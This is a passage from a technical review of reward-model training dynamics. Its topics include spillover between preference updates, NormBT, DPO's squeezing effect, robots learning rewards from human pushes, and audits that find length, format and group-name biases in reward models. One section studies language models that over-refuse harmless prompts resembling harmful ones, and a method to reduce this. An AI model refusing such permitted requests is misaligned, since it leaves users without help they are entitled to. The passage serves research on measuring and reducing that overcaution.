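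| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
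| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Both kinds of model ranked more than 99 per cent of their training pairs correctly, so the differences in the table come from how that training affected the scores of other responses.

The starkest result came after training on mathematics, when the explicit models were almost perfect on RewardBench mathematics and the implicit models were close to guessing. Razin and colleagues treat this test as a change of wording within a familiar subject.

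The chat results support their account less clearly. The explicit models were more accurate on every version of the chat data, but paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by about 6.5 points, and translation lowered that of the explicit models more. Most of the gap between the two kinds was already present on the ordinary test pairs. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary test responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words. This is plausible, but it means that comparing original with paraphrased chat adds little independent evidence.

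When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit models often did as well as the explicit ones or better. They were 22 points more accurate on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat, and more accurate on code after training on either chat or mathematics. Razin and colleagues don't know why. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model scored slightly below 50 per cent on chat, so neither had learned anything useful about it.

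### Testing other explanations

A common explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models is that their task is harder. An explicit model only has to recognise good responses, whereas raising the implicit reward for a response also makes the language model more likely to produce it. If writing a correct answer is harder than checking one, the implicit model should perform worse.

Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. An implicit model can reward every correct answer at least δ more than every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A language model that produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to tell every correct answer from every wrong one and still produce a correct answer fewer than three times in a billion.

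They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be very hard to find in large networks. They trained both kinds of reward model, using a language model with 1 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes through networks of 10 points. On 200 new networks, the implicit models were 99.3 per cent accurate and the explicit ones 98.0 per cent. When the researchers asked the implicit models for a route through each network, none was valid.

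Two other differences between the models might have caused the gap. An explicit model uses only the representation of the complete response, while an implicit one also uses the representations of unfinished text. Only the implicit reward involves a reference model. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap remained when the explicit model scored the average of the representations in the response, and when the implicit model had no reference.

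A third design supports the token-based explanation. This reward model puts the prompt and response into a question about whether the answer is correct, and its reward is the probability of the word "Yes". The reward is a token probability, as in the implicit model, but always for the same token. In most tests, this design generalised to new wordings about as well as the explicit models.

Since the data, the loss and the starting model were the same, the difference in accuracy must have come from how the reward was computed. Spillover therefore affects which unseen responses a trained reward model ranks correctly. But the experiment doesn't show how much of an explicit model's remaining error comes from spillover, because both kinds of model shared parameters across responses. The models were also small and were trained on far fewer pairs than commercial developers can collect. Accuracy on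 pairs gives little indication of what a system would do if it searched for responses with high rewards.

### Subtle pairs get weak updates

Some preference pairs change the shared parameters much more than others, even when the model is equally wrong about them. The linear update for a preference pair, α (1 − p) d, grows with the difference d between the two responses' features as well as with the prediction error, 1 − p. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive the equivalent for a whole explicit reward model:

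size of gradient ≤ (1 − p) × k × ‖h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)‖

Double bars denote vector length, so the last factor is the distance between the two hidden representations. For the scoring layer alone, k is 1 and the two sides are equal. For the whole network, k is √(1 + (L‖u‖)²), where L is an assumed limit on how much the lower layers' gradients for the two responses can differ per unit of that distance.

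This is only an upper limit, and a distant pair could still produce a small gradient. So Xie and colleagues checked whether the distance predicts the size of the gradient after removing the factor for prediction error. The correlation was 0.93 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training.

They then measured gradients on RewardBench. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients grew steadily with distance. The reasoning category had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient, while chat and safety pairs were much farther apart. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other fulfils it, so the two have little in common. One reasoning pair consists of two programs to find a number's largest prime factor, which differ by a single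 letter that makes one of them wrong.

An example shows how this skews the shared weights. Suppose a linear reward model has two features, length and correctness, with both weights at zero and a step size of 0.1. In a chat pair, the chosen answer is 10 units longer, so d is (10, 0). In a coding pair, the correct answer is one unit shorter than the wrong one, so d is (−1, 1). An update on the chat pair lowers the correct coding answer's reward relative to the wrong one by 0.5. The coding pair's own update, starting from zero weights, would raise it by only 0.1. Repeated passes over both pairs would eventually correct this, but Xie and colleagues made only one pass through their data.

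Their correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

μ / ‖h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)‖

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches. A pair at half the average distance counts double, and a pair at twice the average distance counts half. In the example, the coding pair's own update would now shift its gap about 1.4 times as much as the chat pair's update does.

Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on two sets of 80,000 preference pairs, Unified-Feedback and Skywork. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench as a percentage.

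| Model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary loss | Average, NormBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Reasoning improved the most in all four comparisons, as the theory predicts. Two comparisons also showed sizeable gains in another category, with 2.5 points on safety for Llama trained on Unified-Feedback and 2.5 on chat for Gemma trained on Skywork. Among the pairs that only one of the two models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was clearest for the closest pairs. Xie and colleagues also repeated the comparison with five random seeds and 40,000 training pairs. Reasoning improved by 5.2 points, with an error of 2.1, and the other categories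 changed by about half a point or less. In the Skywork runs with Llama, however, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety.

Results were more mixed in the ablations, which removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. Without the running average, reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0 per cent, well below the accuracy with the ordinary loss. Distances change a lot during training, so dividing by the raw distance also changes the overall step size. Replacing distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two representations, removed the gain in reasoning. Gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps the size of each update, raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4 to 78.0 per cent, about half as much as NormBT did. Part of NormBT's benefit may therefore come simply from limiting the largest updates.

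Two responses can also be close because they don't really differ in quality, in which case the label is mostly noise. The ordinary loss gives such pairs little influence, and NormBT would give them more. Xie and colleagues used curated data that excluded pairs with equal ratings, and they warn that noisier data may need more care.

### Updates to a language model's own responses

The same one-step analysis works for language models that generate text, where training changes the probability of a response instead of its score. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) traced how training on one response affects the probabilities of others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's doctoral thesis (2025), describes the effect of one update as the product of three factors: the gap between the prediction and the training target, the similarity between the training input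 and the input whose prediction changes, as measured by the neural tangent kernel, and a normalisation term that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

Fine-tuning sometimes increases false statements. Based on this analysis, Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that one reason is that a model trained on an answer to one question may reuse phrases or facts from it when answering another.

They also use it to explain a puzzle about DPO, which is that training for too long can make even the chosen responses less likely. Part of the explanation, the squeezing effect, comes from normalisation and would occur even if every response had its own separate parameter. Suppose a model can give four responses, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. One gradient step with a step size of 1 that lowers the log-probability of D changes them as follows:

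| Response | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The step lowers D's score before normalisation and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. A therefore gains so much that B and C lose probability, even though the update did not target them. If C was the chosen response, the upward part of the DPO update has to make up for this loss. If the rejected response were instead A, which the model often gives, the same downward step would lower A's probability to about 0.60 and raise all the others. This helps to explain why DPO often works better on-policy, with responses the model itself has recently generated.

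Later work has tried to reduce the squeezing effect by weakening the downward push on rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the effect to rejected responses that the model can already easily classify as bad. Their gradients can remain disproportionately large even though their loss is small. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also weakens the push for the same reason.

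Squeezing affects implicit reward models because their rewards are based on log-probabilities, and the probabilities must sum to one. Explicit reward models don't have this effect because their scores have no such constraint. A fall in the rewards for both responses in a pair doesn't by itself change their ranking, so squeezing is mainly a problem for the text a model generates.

### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

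Language models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to spillover, in which each update on a harmful prompt raises the probability of refusing other prompts in proportion to their kernel with that prompt.

Researchers fine-tuned three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts that were each paired with a refusal. As training continued, the models refused more of both the harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resembled them. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing one ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form also rose to about 10 per cent during the early and middle stages of training.

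Lu and colleagues then estimated the kernel for the first token of the response, using 25 prompts of each type. Its value between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes was high before fine-tuning on refusals and stayed roughly constant during it, so the overlap came from the model's earlier training.

To test whether the overlap caused the unwanted refusals, they added a stage before the usual fine-tuning. This stage trains a middle layer to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently, and keeps the later layers frozen. It substantially reduced the kernel between the two groups. The table shows the effect on OR-Bench, a test set of harmless prompts that look harmful and were not used in the added stage. Safety is the share of responses to harmful prompts that an automated judge rated safe.

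| Model | Harmless prompts answered, usual training (%) | With the added stage (%) | Safety, usual training (%) | With the added stage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72 | 83 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34 | 71 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59 | 85 | 93 | 91 |

This is better evidence than a correlation between refusal rates, because the researchers changed the kernel and then repeated the same fine-tuning. The added stage also gave the models extra information, since it included 250 harmless lookalike prompts. But adding the same kind of prompts to the ordinary fine-tuning data helped much less, and the models answered 69, 53 and 59 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts. Separating the representations therefore seems to help beyond the effect of the extra examples.

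It also lowered accuracy on some general-knowledge tests, for example from 45 to 39 per cent on one test for the Llama model, and an automated judge preferred the two larger models' responses less often than those from the usual training. The experiment tested what language models write and didn't involve a reward model. A reward model trained to favour refusals of harmful requests could make the same mistake if its representations grouped harmless lookalikes with harmful prompts, but confirming this would need a separate test.

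## When one human correction changes several of a robot's reward weights

When a person corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the robot can change its reward and its plan before the task ends. In most of these experiments, the reward is linear and has two or three features chosen by the designers, so researchers can see which weights a push changed and compare them with what the person wanted. The tasks are also short, often about 15 seconds. If a push causes an unwanted change, the person has to push again to correct it, whereas in training a language-model reward model, thousands of later updates may cancel such a change.

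### Learning from approval

In TAMER, an earlier method from *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a person watches an agent and, instead of pushing it, signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent learns to predict this signal for each action in each state and takes the action with the highest predicted signal. In the paper's experiments, the predictions came from a linear model trained by gradient descent, so one button press also changed the predictions for other states and actions with overlapping features.

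Knox and Stone wanted this effect, and said the learner should ideally generalise to all unseen states. The effect made learning fast. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) reports that TAMER agents playing Tetris cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. None of the four comparison programs, which learned without a trainer, cleared more than 5 by then. But the best of those programs cleared over 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. The comparison doesn't show whether unwanted generalisation, the features or the trainers' skill limited the TAMER agents' scores.

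A trainer who is watching can correct some of the harmful spillover. Knox and Stone explain that a good trainer keeps punishing an undesired action until the agent predicts a higher signal for another action. This would also work when the undesired action came from a correction made elsewhere, but only in states the agent visits while the trainer is watching. The agent keeps using its model after the trainer leaves. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended Knox and Stone's approach to tasks with high-dimensional states.

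An agent can learn from a button press how good an action was, but not which of the action's features mattered. A push is more informative because it has a direction.

### How a push changes the weights

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed a way to learn from pushes, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, develop further. Write ξ for a trajectory, the path of the arm from start to goal, Φ(ξ) for the total of each feature along it, and θ for the weights. The reward is

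R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ)

The robot plans the trajectory ξ_R with the highest reward under its current weights. When a person pushes the arm, the robot bends the planned path around the pushed point while keeping both ends fixed. It treats the bent path, ξ_H, as the one the person wanted, and updates every weight by the change in its feature:

new θ = θ + α ( Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) )

It then replans the whole path with the new weights.

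This is the linear update for a preference pair without the factor 1 − p, where the bent path is the chosen response and the original path is the rejected one. Losey and colleagues start from a probability model of how people push and approximate its normalising term to make it fast enough to use during a task. The resulting log-likelihood is linear in the weights, so its slope doesn't shrink as the robot comes to agree with the person. The current weights are the starting weights plus α times the sum of all the feature changes so far, so an unintended change remains until pushes in the opposite direction cancel it.

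The spread of a correction also makes the method useful. If a person pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the robot will also stay farther from an obstacle it hasn't reached yet. In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that updates its reward after each push with one that only bends its path. Both had to carry a cup to its goal without passing over a laptop. The robot that updated its reward learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

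The same spread causes trouble when a push changes something by accident. Suppose a robot is carrying a full coffee cup, and its reward depends on the cup's tilt and height above the table. Each feature is between 0 and 1 at every moment, and Φ sums each feature's values along the path. The weight on height starts at 0 and the weight on tilt at −0.1, so the reward slightly favors an upright cup.

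The person pushes the arm down to lower the cup, but the push also turns the wrist. The total height falls from 6 to 2 and the total tilt rises from 0 to 1.5. With α set to 0.1, the weight on height changes by −0.4 and the weight on tilt by +0.15.

| | Weight on height | Weight on tilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the push | 0 | −0.1 |
| After the push, updating both weights | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| After the push, updating only the weight on height | −0.4 | −0.1 |

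If the robot updates both weights, tilting the cup now earns a reward. The next plan will lower the cup, as the person wanted, but will also tilt it whenever the reward for doing so outweighs any penalty for the extra movement.

The person now has to push again to straighten the cup. Suppose this push reduces the total tilt by 1.5 but also raises the total height by 1. The weight on tilt returns to −0.1, but the weight on height goes from −0.4 to −0.3, so the robot has lost a quarter of what it learned from the first push.

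### Changing one weight at a time

Losey and colleagues address this problem by assuming that each push is meant to change only one feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the coffee example, height changed by 4 and tilt by 1.5, so the robot updates only the weight on height.

The rule for choosing which weight to update comes from calculating how the features of the best path would change if a single weight changed. The robot should pick the weight for which this pattern best matches the feature changes caused by the push. Calculating the pattern takes too long during a task, so the rule assumes that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature, and the robot picks the weight whose feature changed most. The features are also scaled to have the same sensitivity. Otherwise, measuring height in millimetres instead of metres could make its change the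 largest every time.

The rule can still choose the wrong feature. If a clumsy push lowers the total height by 1 and raises the total tilt by 1.5, the robot learns to favour tilting and learns nothing about height, which is worse than updating both. When a person means to change two features at once, such as by lowering and straightening the cup in one push, the robot learns only from the larger change. The person can correct the other feature a moment later, because the robot chooses again at each time step.

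Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules with a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to their body. When the simulated pushes were exact, both rules gave the same result. When the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup toward the person, the person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight and 3.56 if it updated one. This confirms that updating one weight can save effort, but the simulated person wanted to change only one feature, as that rule assumes.

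### What happened when people did the pushing

Losey and colleagues then ran two studies with a seven-joint robot arm. In one, ten people corrected a robot that learned from their pushes and another that yielded to each push but then returned to its original plan. The tasks were to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table and keep it away from a laptop. Learning significantly reduced the participants' effort, the time they spent pushing and the error in the robot's path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other. They didn't find it more predictable. Only one weight could change in each task, so the study didn't test whether corrections cause unintended changes to other weights.

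The other study tested the two update rules with twelve people. The robot's reward included path length and the cup's height above the table and orientation. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high but at the correct angle. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong. The results table compares updating one weight at a time with updating all of them. The height and angle entries describe the path the robot would plan with its final weights.

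| Measure | Only height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Error in the cup's angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Error in the cup's height | Larger | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

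Updating one weight at a time therefore did best in the task where people had to change both the height and the angle. They could correct each with a separate push, and each push interfered less with what the robot had already learned. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected what the robot had learned about the angle but left a larger error in the height. Losey and colleagues call this result surprising. One possible reason is that some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot would have learned nothing about height from them. Losey and colleagues suggest instead that the rule's advantage depends on how complex the teaching task is.

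Participants thought the robot was better at learning what they meant when it updated one weight at a time, and that they had to undo its mistakes less often. But they did not feel more successful at teaching it, and the paths the robot followed were about equally good overall under both rules. Losey and colleagues had told them which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so they may have adapted their pushes to it. People who don't know the rule might combine several corrections in one push more often.

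### When the robot lacks the right feature

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person wants to change. Suppose a person pushes the arm sideways because it is too close to them, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If the push also lowers the arm slightly, the robot will learn to carry things closer to the table. Updating one weight at a time doesn't help, because height may be the only one of the robot's features that changed.

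Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, propose that the robot should check whether its features explain the push before learning from it. Their method assumes that people don't waste effort. If someone had wanted only to lower the arm, they would have pushed it straight down. The robot therefore calculates u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u. Its confidence that its features explain the push is

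β = k / ( 2 ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

where k is the number of independent directions in which a push can act.

For a simplified arm that moves only sideways and up or down, k is 2. If a person pushes it with a force of 3 sideways and 1 down, the squared size of the push is 10. A force of 1 straight down, with a squared size of 1, would have lowered the arm just as much. The difference is 9, so the confidence is 2 / (2 × 9), or about 0.11. If the sideways force had been only 0.5, the squared size would have been 1.25 and the confidence 4.

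Bobu and colleagues convert the confidence into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, using recorded pushes for which they knew whether it did. The robot makes the full update if the probability is 1, part of the update if it is between 0 and 1, and no update if it is 0.

To collect those recordings, they asked twelve people to push a robot arm carrying a cup. Each push was meant to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its orientation. The robot did not learn during these trials. The researchers then calculated what its confidence would have been with different sets of features. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person meant to correct. When the robot lacked that feature, the push still changed the known features enough to cause substantial unintended learning under the ordinary rule.

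In a further study with twelve participants, Bobu and colleagues compared a robot that always made the full update with one that adjusted the update according to its confidence. Using confidence significantly reduced errors in the robot's path on the two tasks where it lacked the relevant feature, but made no significant difference on the two where it had the feature. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small increase in error on those last two tasks. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot used its confidence, but didn't rate it as better at completing or understanding the task. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to full demonstrations of a task.

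This method limits how much a push can wrongly change the reward weights, but it can't teach the robot what the person wanted. Low confidence can mean that the robot lacks the relevant feature or that the person pushed clumsily to correct a feature it already has, since the push wastes effort in either case. Learning less from the push makes sense either way, but the robot needs to learn a new feature only if one is missing.

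### Teaching the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) adds that step. When the confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to demonstrate the missing feature. To teach it about distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels right. A neural network then learns a feature that decreases along the path, using the Bradley-Terry formula to compare earlier states with later ones. A path with 10 states gives 45 comparisons, so a few demonstrations provide a lot of training data. The robot then goes back to the original push and updates the weight of the feature that changed most, which should now be the new one.

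The new feature can itself be wrong, because the network must infer which properties of the scene explain the demonstration. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* reports difficulty training on the arm's positions and orientations together, because they were correlated in misleading ways. The researchers therefore used only positions for some features and only orientations for others, which ruled out some wrong explanations in advance.

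Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot may already have the right feature but have learned it in a way that doesn't carry over to a new scene. In their example, a vase stood on the laptop during training. When the laptop moves and the vase stays behind, the robot has to work out which of them the feature should follow. If the robot added a feature every time its confidence was low, it would accumulate overlapping features and have more ways to misinterpret a push. Lourenço and colleagues instead use the person's corrections near an object to work out whether an existing feature depends on that object. If it does, they retrain the feature on artificial examples with the object in other places.

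### Moving the objects instead of the robot

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) avoids these side effects by having the robot replay the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Features that depend only on the motion have the same values before and after the correction, so they cancel out of the update, just as features shared by both responses cancel in a preference pair.

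Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup standing next to a laptop, where the robot was supposed to avoid the laptop but not the cup. They compared the method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* with three models of their own. Demonstrations that moved the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and none of the four models learned that only the laptop mattered. All of them heavily penalized the area around both objects' starting positions.

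When the demonstrations moved the laptop instead, a relational model learned a cost close to the correct one. It scores each object separately, using the object's type, properties and position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop changes the laptop's relative position but not the cup's, so the model can attribute the change to the laptop. Two graph models, which also consider relations between objects, learned to avoid too wide an area. The older method didn't connect the cost to the laptop at all. Better demonstrations were therefore not enough, and the model also needed features that distinguished the two objects.

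This result is preliminary. Ngui and colleagues created the demonstrations themselves and ran each condition with five random seeds. They plan a user study but have not reported one, so it is unclear how people would edit a scene in practice. If someone moved the laptop and the cup together, the correction would be ambiguous again.

Even a clean edit shows only which object matters, not why. A person might move the laptop because it is in the arm's way or because it is too close to an open cup. The relational model includes only the relation between the hand and each object, so it can't represent the second explanation. That restriction helped in this test, but it would prevent the model from learning a preference about the distance between the laptop and the cup. Edits to the scene also can't teach the robot to move more slowly or hold its arm differently, so Ngui and colleagues recommend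 using them alongside pushes.

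## Audits of trained reward models

The robot experiments involved two or three weights whose meanings the designers had chosen. A reward model built from a language model has billions of parameters, and outsiders often know little about its training data. They can still audit the finished model by changing an input in a way that shouldn't matter and checking whether the scores or the ranking change.

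### Rewording the input

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the labelled pairs in RewardBench. Some were everyday, such as paraphrases and typos, and others were artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks before and after the prompt and each response. None should change which response is better, although an automatic paraphrase sometimes alters the meaning slightly.

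The ten reward models in the test were among the best on RewardBench and had between 3 billion and about 70 billion parameters. Seven scored each response, and the other three were language models that read both responses and chose one. Accuracy fell substantially for both types and at all sizes, and some changes reduced it to below 50 per cent. The most accurate scoring model on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so RewardBench may also rank the models misleadingly.

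In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward model accuracy fell in one case from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

That model was still right in most swapped pairs, so its scores didn't depend on format alone. For a rough estimate, suppose the score gaps follow a bell curve with the same spread in both tests, and format adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Accuracies of 95 and 73 per cent then imply that correctness contributes about twice as much to the average gap as format does. If both answers had the same format, accuracy would be about 87 per cent.

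Spillover could produce this error if the training data had the same quirk. Each update would raise the weights on both correctness and the box, as in the earlier example with long correct answers. But an audit of the finished model can't show what was in the training data.

### Length and tone

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted reward against length for 4,000 responses and found that it rose strongly with length. The reward model had been trained on Anthropic's HH data, a public collection of human judgements about which chat responses are more helpful or harmless.

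On mathematics problems, reward models can have the opposite bias, against longer solutions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, grouped the preferred solutions in a test set by length and compared the average reward in each group. The ordinary reward model gave clearly lower rewards to longer solutions.

Neither pattern proves that length itself changed the score. A longer chat response may contain more useful information, and a longer solution may belong to a harder problem. Comparing scores across different prompts is also risky, because Bradley-Terry training does not determine the overall score level for each prompt. Padding or trimming a response while keeping its content and prompt the same would better isolate the effect of length.

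Yang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of tone. They added a stock opening phrase that promises to do what the user asked to 80 per cent of the chosen responses in the HH training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. If they did so independently, 64 per cent of the pairs had the phrase only in the chosen response and 4 per cent only in the rejected one. A model with the phrase as its only feature would give it a weight of ln 16, or about 2.8, and predict that the response containing it wins 94 per cent of the time.

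They then added the phrase to both chosen and rejected test responses with a probability of 0.3, so it no longer indicated which was better. The ordinary reward model averaged 59.2 per cent accuracy on the HH test sets, compared with 70.6 per cent when both training and testing used unaltered data.

This result comes close to identifying a cause, because the researchers planted the misleading pattern themselves. But they also started from a language model they had trained to begin most of its answers with the same phrase. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from the preference pairs, from features the reward model inherited, or both. Repeating the run with an unaltered starting model would separate these two possible causes.

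### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor who changes existing responses can find only errors near those responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more widely by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 answers for models based on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3.

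The audit covered ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine of them ranked in the top 20 on RewardBench in January 2025.

Two models from the same developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based model put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The Llama-based model gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity". Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, which is reasonable because they don't answer the question, but it also gave "homosexuals" −11.3, the second-lowest score in its vocabulary.

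Christian and colleagues also searched for two- and three-token answers that the Gemma-based model scored extremely high or low. Sequences containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring answers both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. This suggests that the model penalises the word almost regardless of the question. If it had only learned that the group was bad, it should have scored the word higher as an answer to the second question.

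The researchers attribute this to training data that mention these groups disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses. Each update against a hateful response would then also lower the scores of harmless responses that name the same group. This would be spillover, and training on enough chosen responses that mention the groups harmlessly should correct it. The explanation is plausible, but Christian and colleagues note that poor documentation of the training data makes it hard to trace such behaviour to a specific choice.

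The human ranking used for comparison came from a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The data covered over 7,000 items and 1.8 million comparisons. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking, but its average rank across the reward models was about 6,591st. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between the human ranking and a model, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the human ranking agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs, and two models agreed on about 78 per cent.

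The site's visitors are not a representative sample, and they also saw pictures. One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, so the models' scores for them may be less reliable than their scores for ordinary responses.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models when they asked for the greatest thing, in two when they asked for the best, and in eight when they asked for the worst. During pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, a language model learns to give common words higher probabilities, and some of this may carry over into the reward model.

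### What the base model contributes

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*) tested the role of pretraining by training their own reward models from two language models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), with identical preference pairs and training settings. They then compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", with those for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

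The Llama-based reward model ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based one did, and the Gemma-based model ranked relationship words higher. When the models were trained on 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest early in training, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another data set, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs. A reward model based on Qwen, a third family of language models, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

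Biased labels can't explain the difference between the two models, because both learned from the same labels. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, before and after instruction tuning. The experiment explains why the reward models disagree, but it doesn't determine how wrong either is or which is closer to what people value.

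Pretraining and spillover probably combine to produce these preferences. The scoring layer is normally new, so it has no consistent preference for "love" or "freedom" when reward training begins. That preference has to come mostly from updates on other responses, and the features from pretraining determine which words those updates affect. Updates on the same preference pairs therefore spill over differently when the base model changes.

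### From an error to its cause

Preference data often isn't enough to distinguish a feature that people care about from one that merely accompanies it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers on this problem, including one by Tien and colleagues (2023).

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model overrates long answers. Retraining it with one thing changed can help to identify the cause.

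| Possible cause | How to test it |
| --- | --- |
| Raters rewarded length regardless of quality | Retrain with labels from more careful raters |
| Few pairs had a short answer beating a long one | Add such pairs and retrain |
| The base model's features mixed length with quality | Train another base model on the same pairs |
| Updates on one kind of prompt spread to others | Retrain without those prompts, and separately without the same number of random ones |

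A successful fix doesn't always identify the cause. Adding pairs in which short answers win would reduce the credit for length even if biased raters had caused that credit. Removing all the essay prompts would stop the spillover from essays, but it would also change the coverage of the data. The most convincing evidence would come from trying several such fixes on the same model.

Retraining a large model for every suspicious group of examples is expensive. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. They approximate how the loss on a chosen validation set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

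influence of pair i = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇L is the gradient of the validation loss, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on pair i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive influence means the pair raises the validation loss. Without H⁻¹, the formula would give the effect of a single gradient step per unit of step size. H⁻¹ accounts for how the change would affect the loss on the other training examples.

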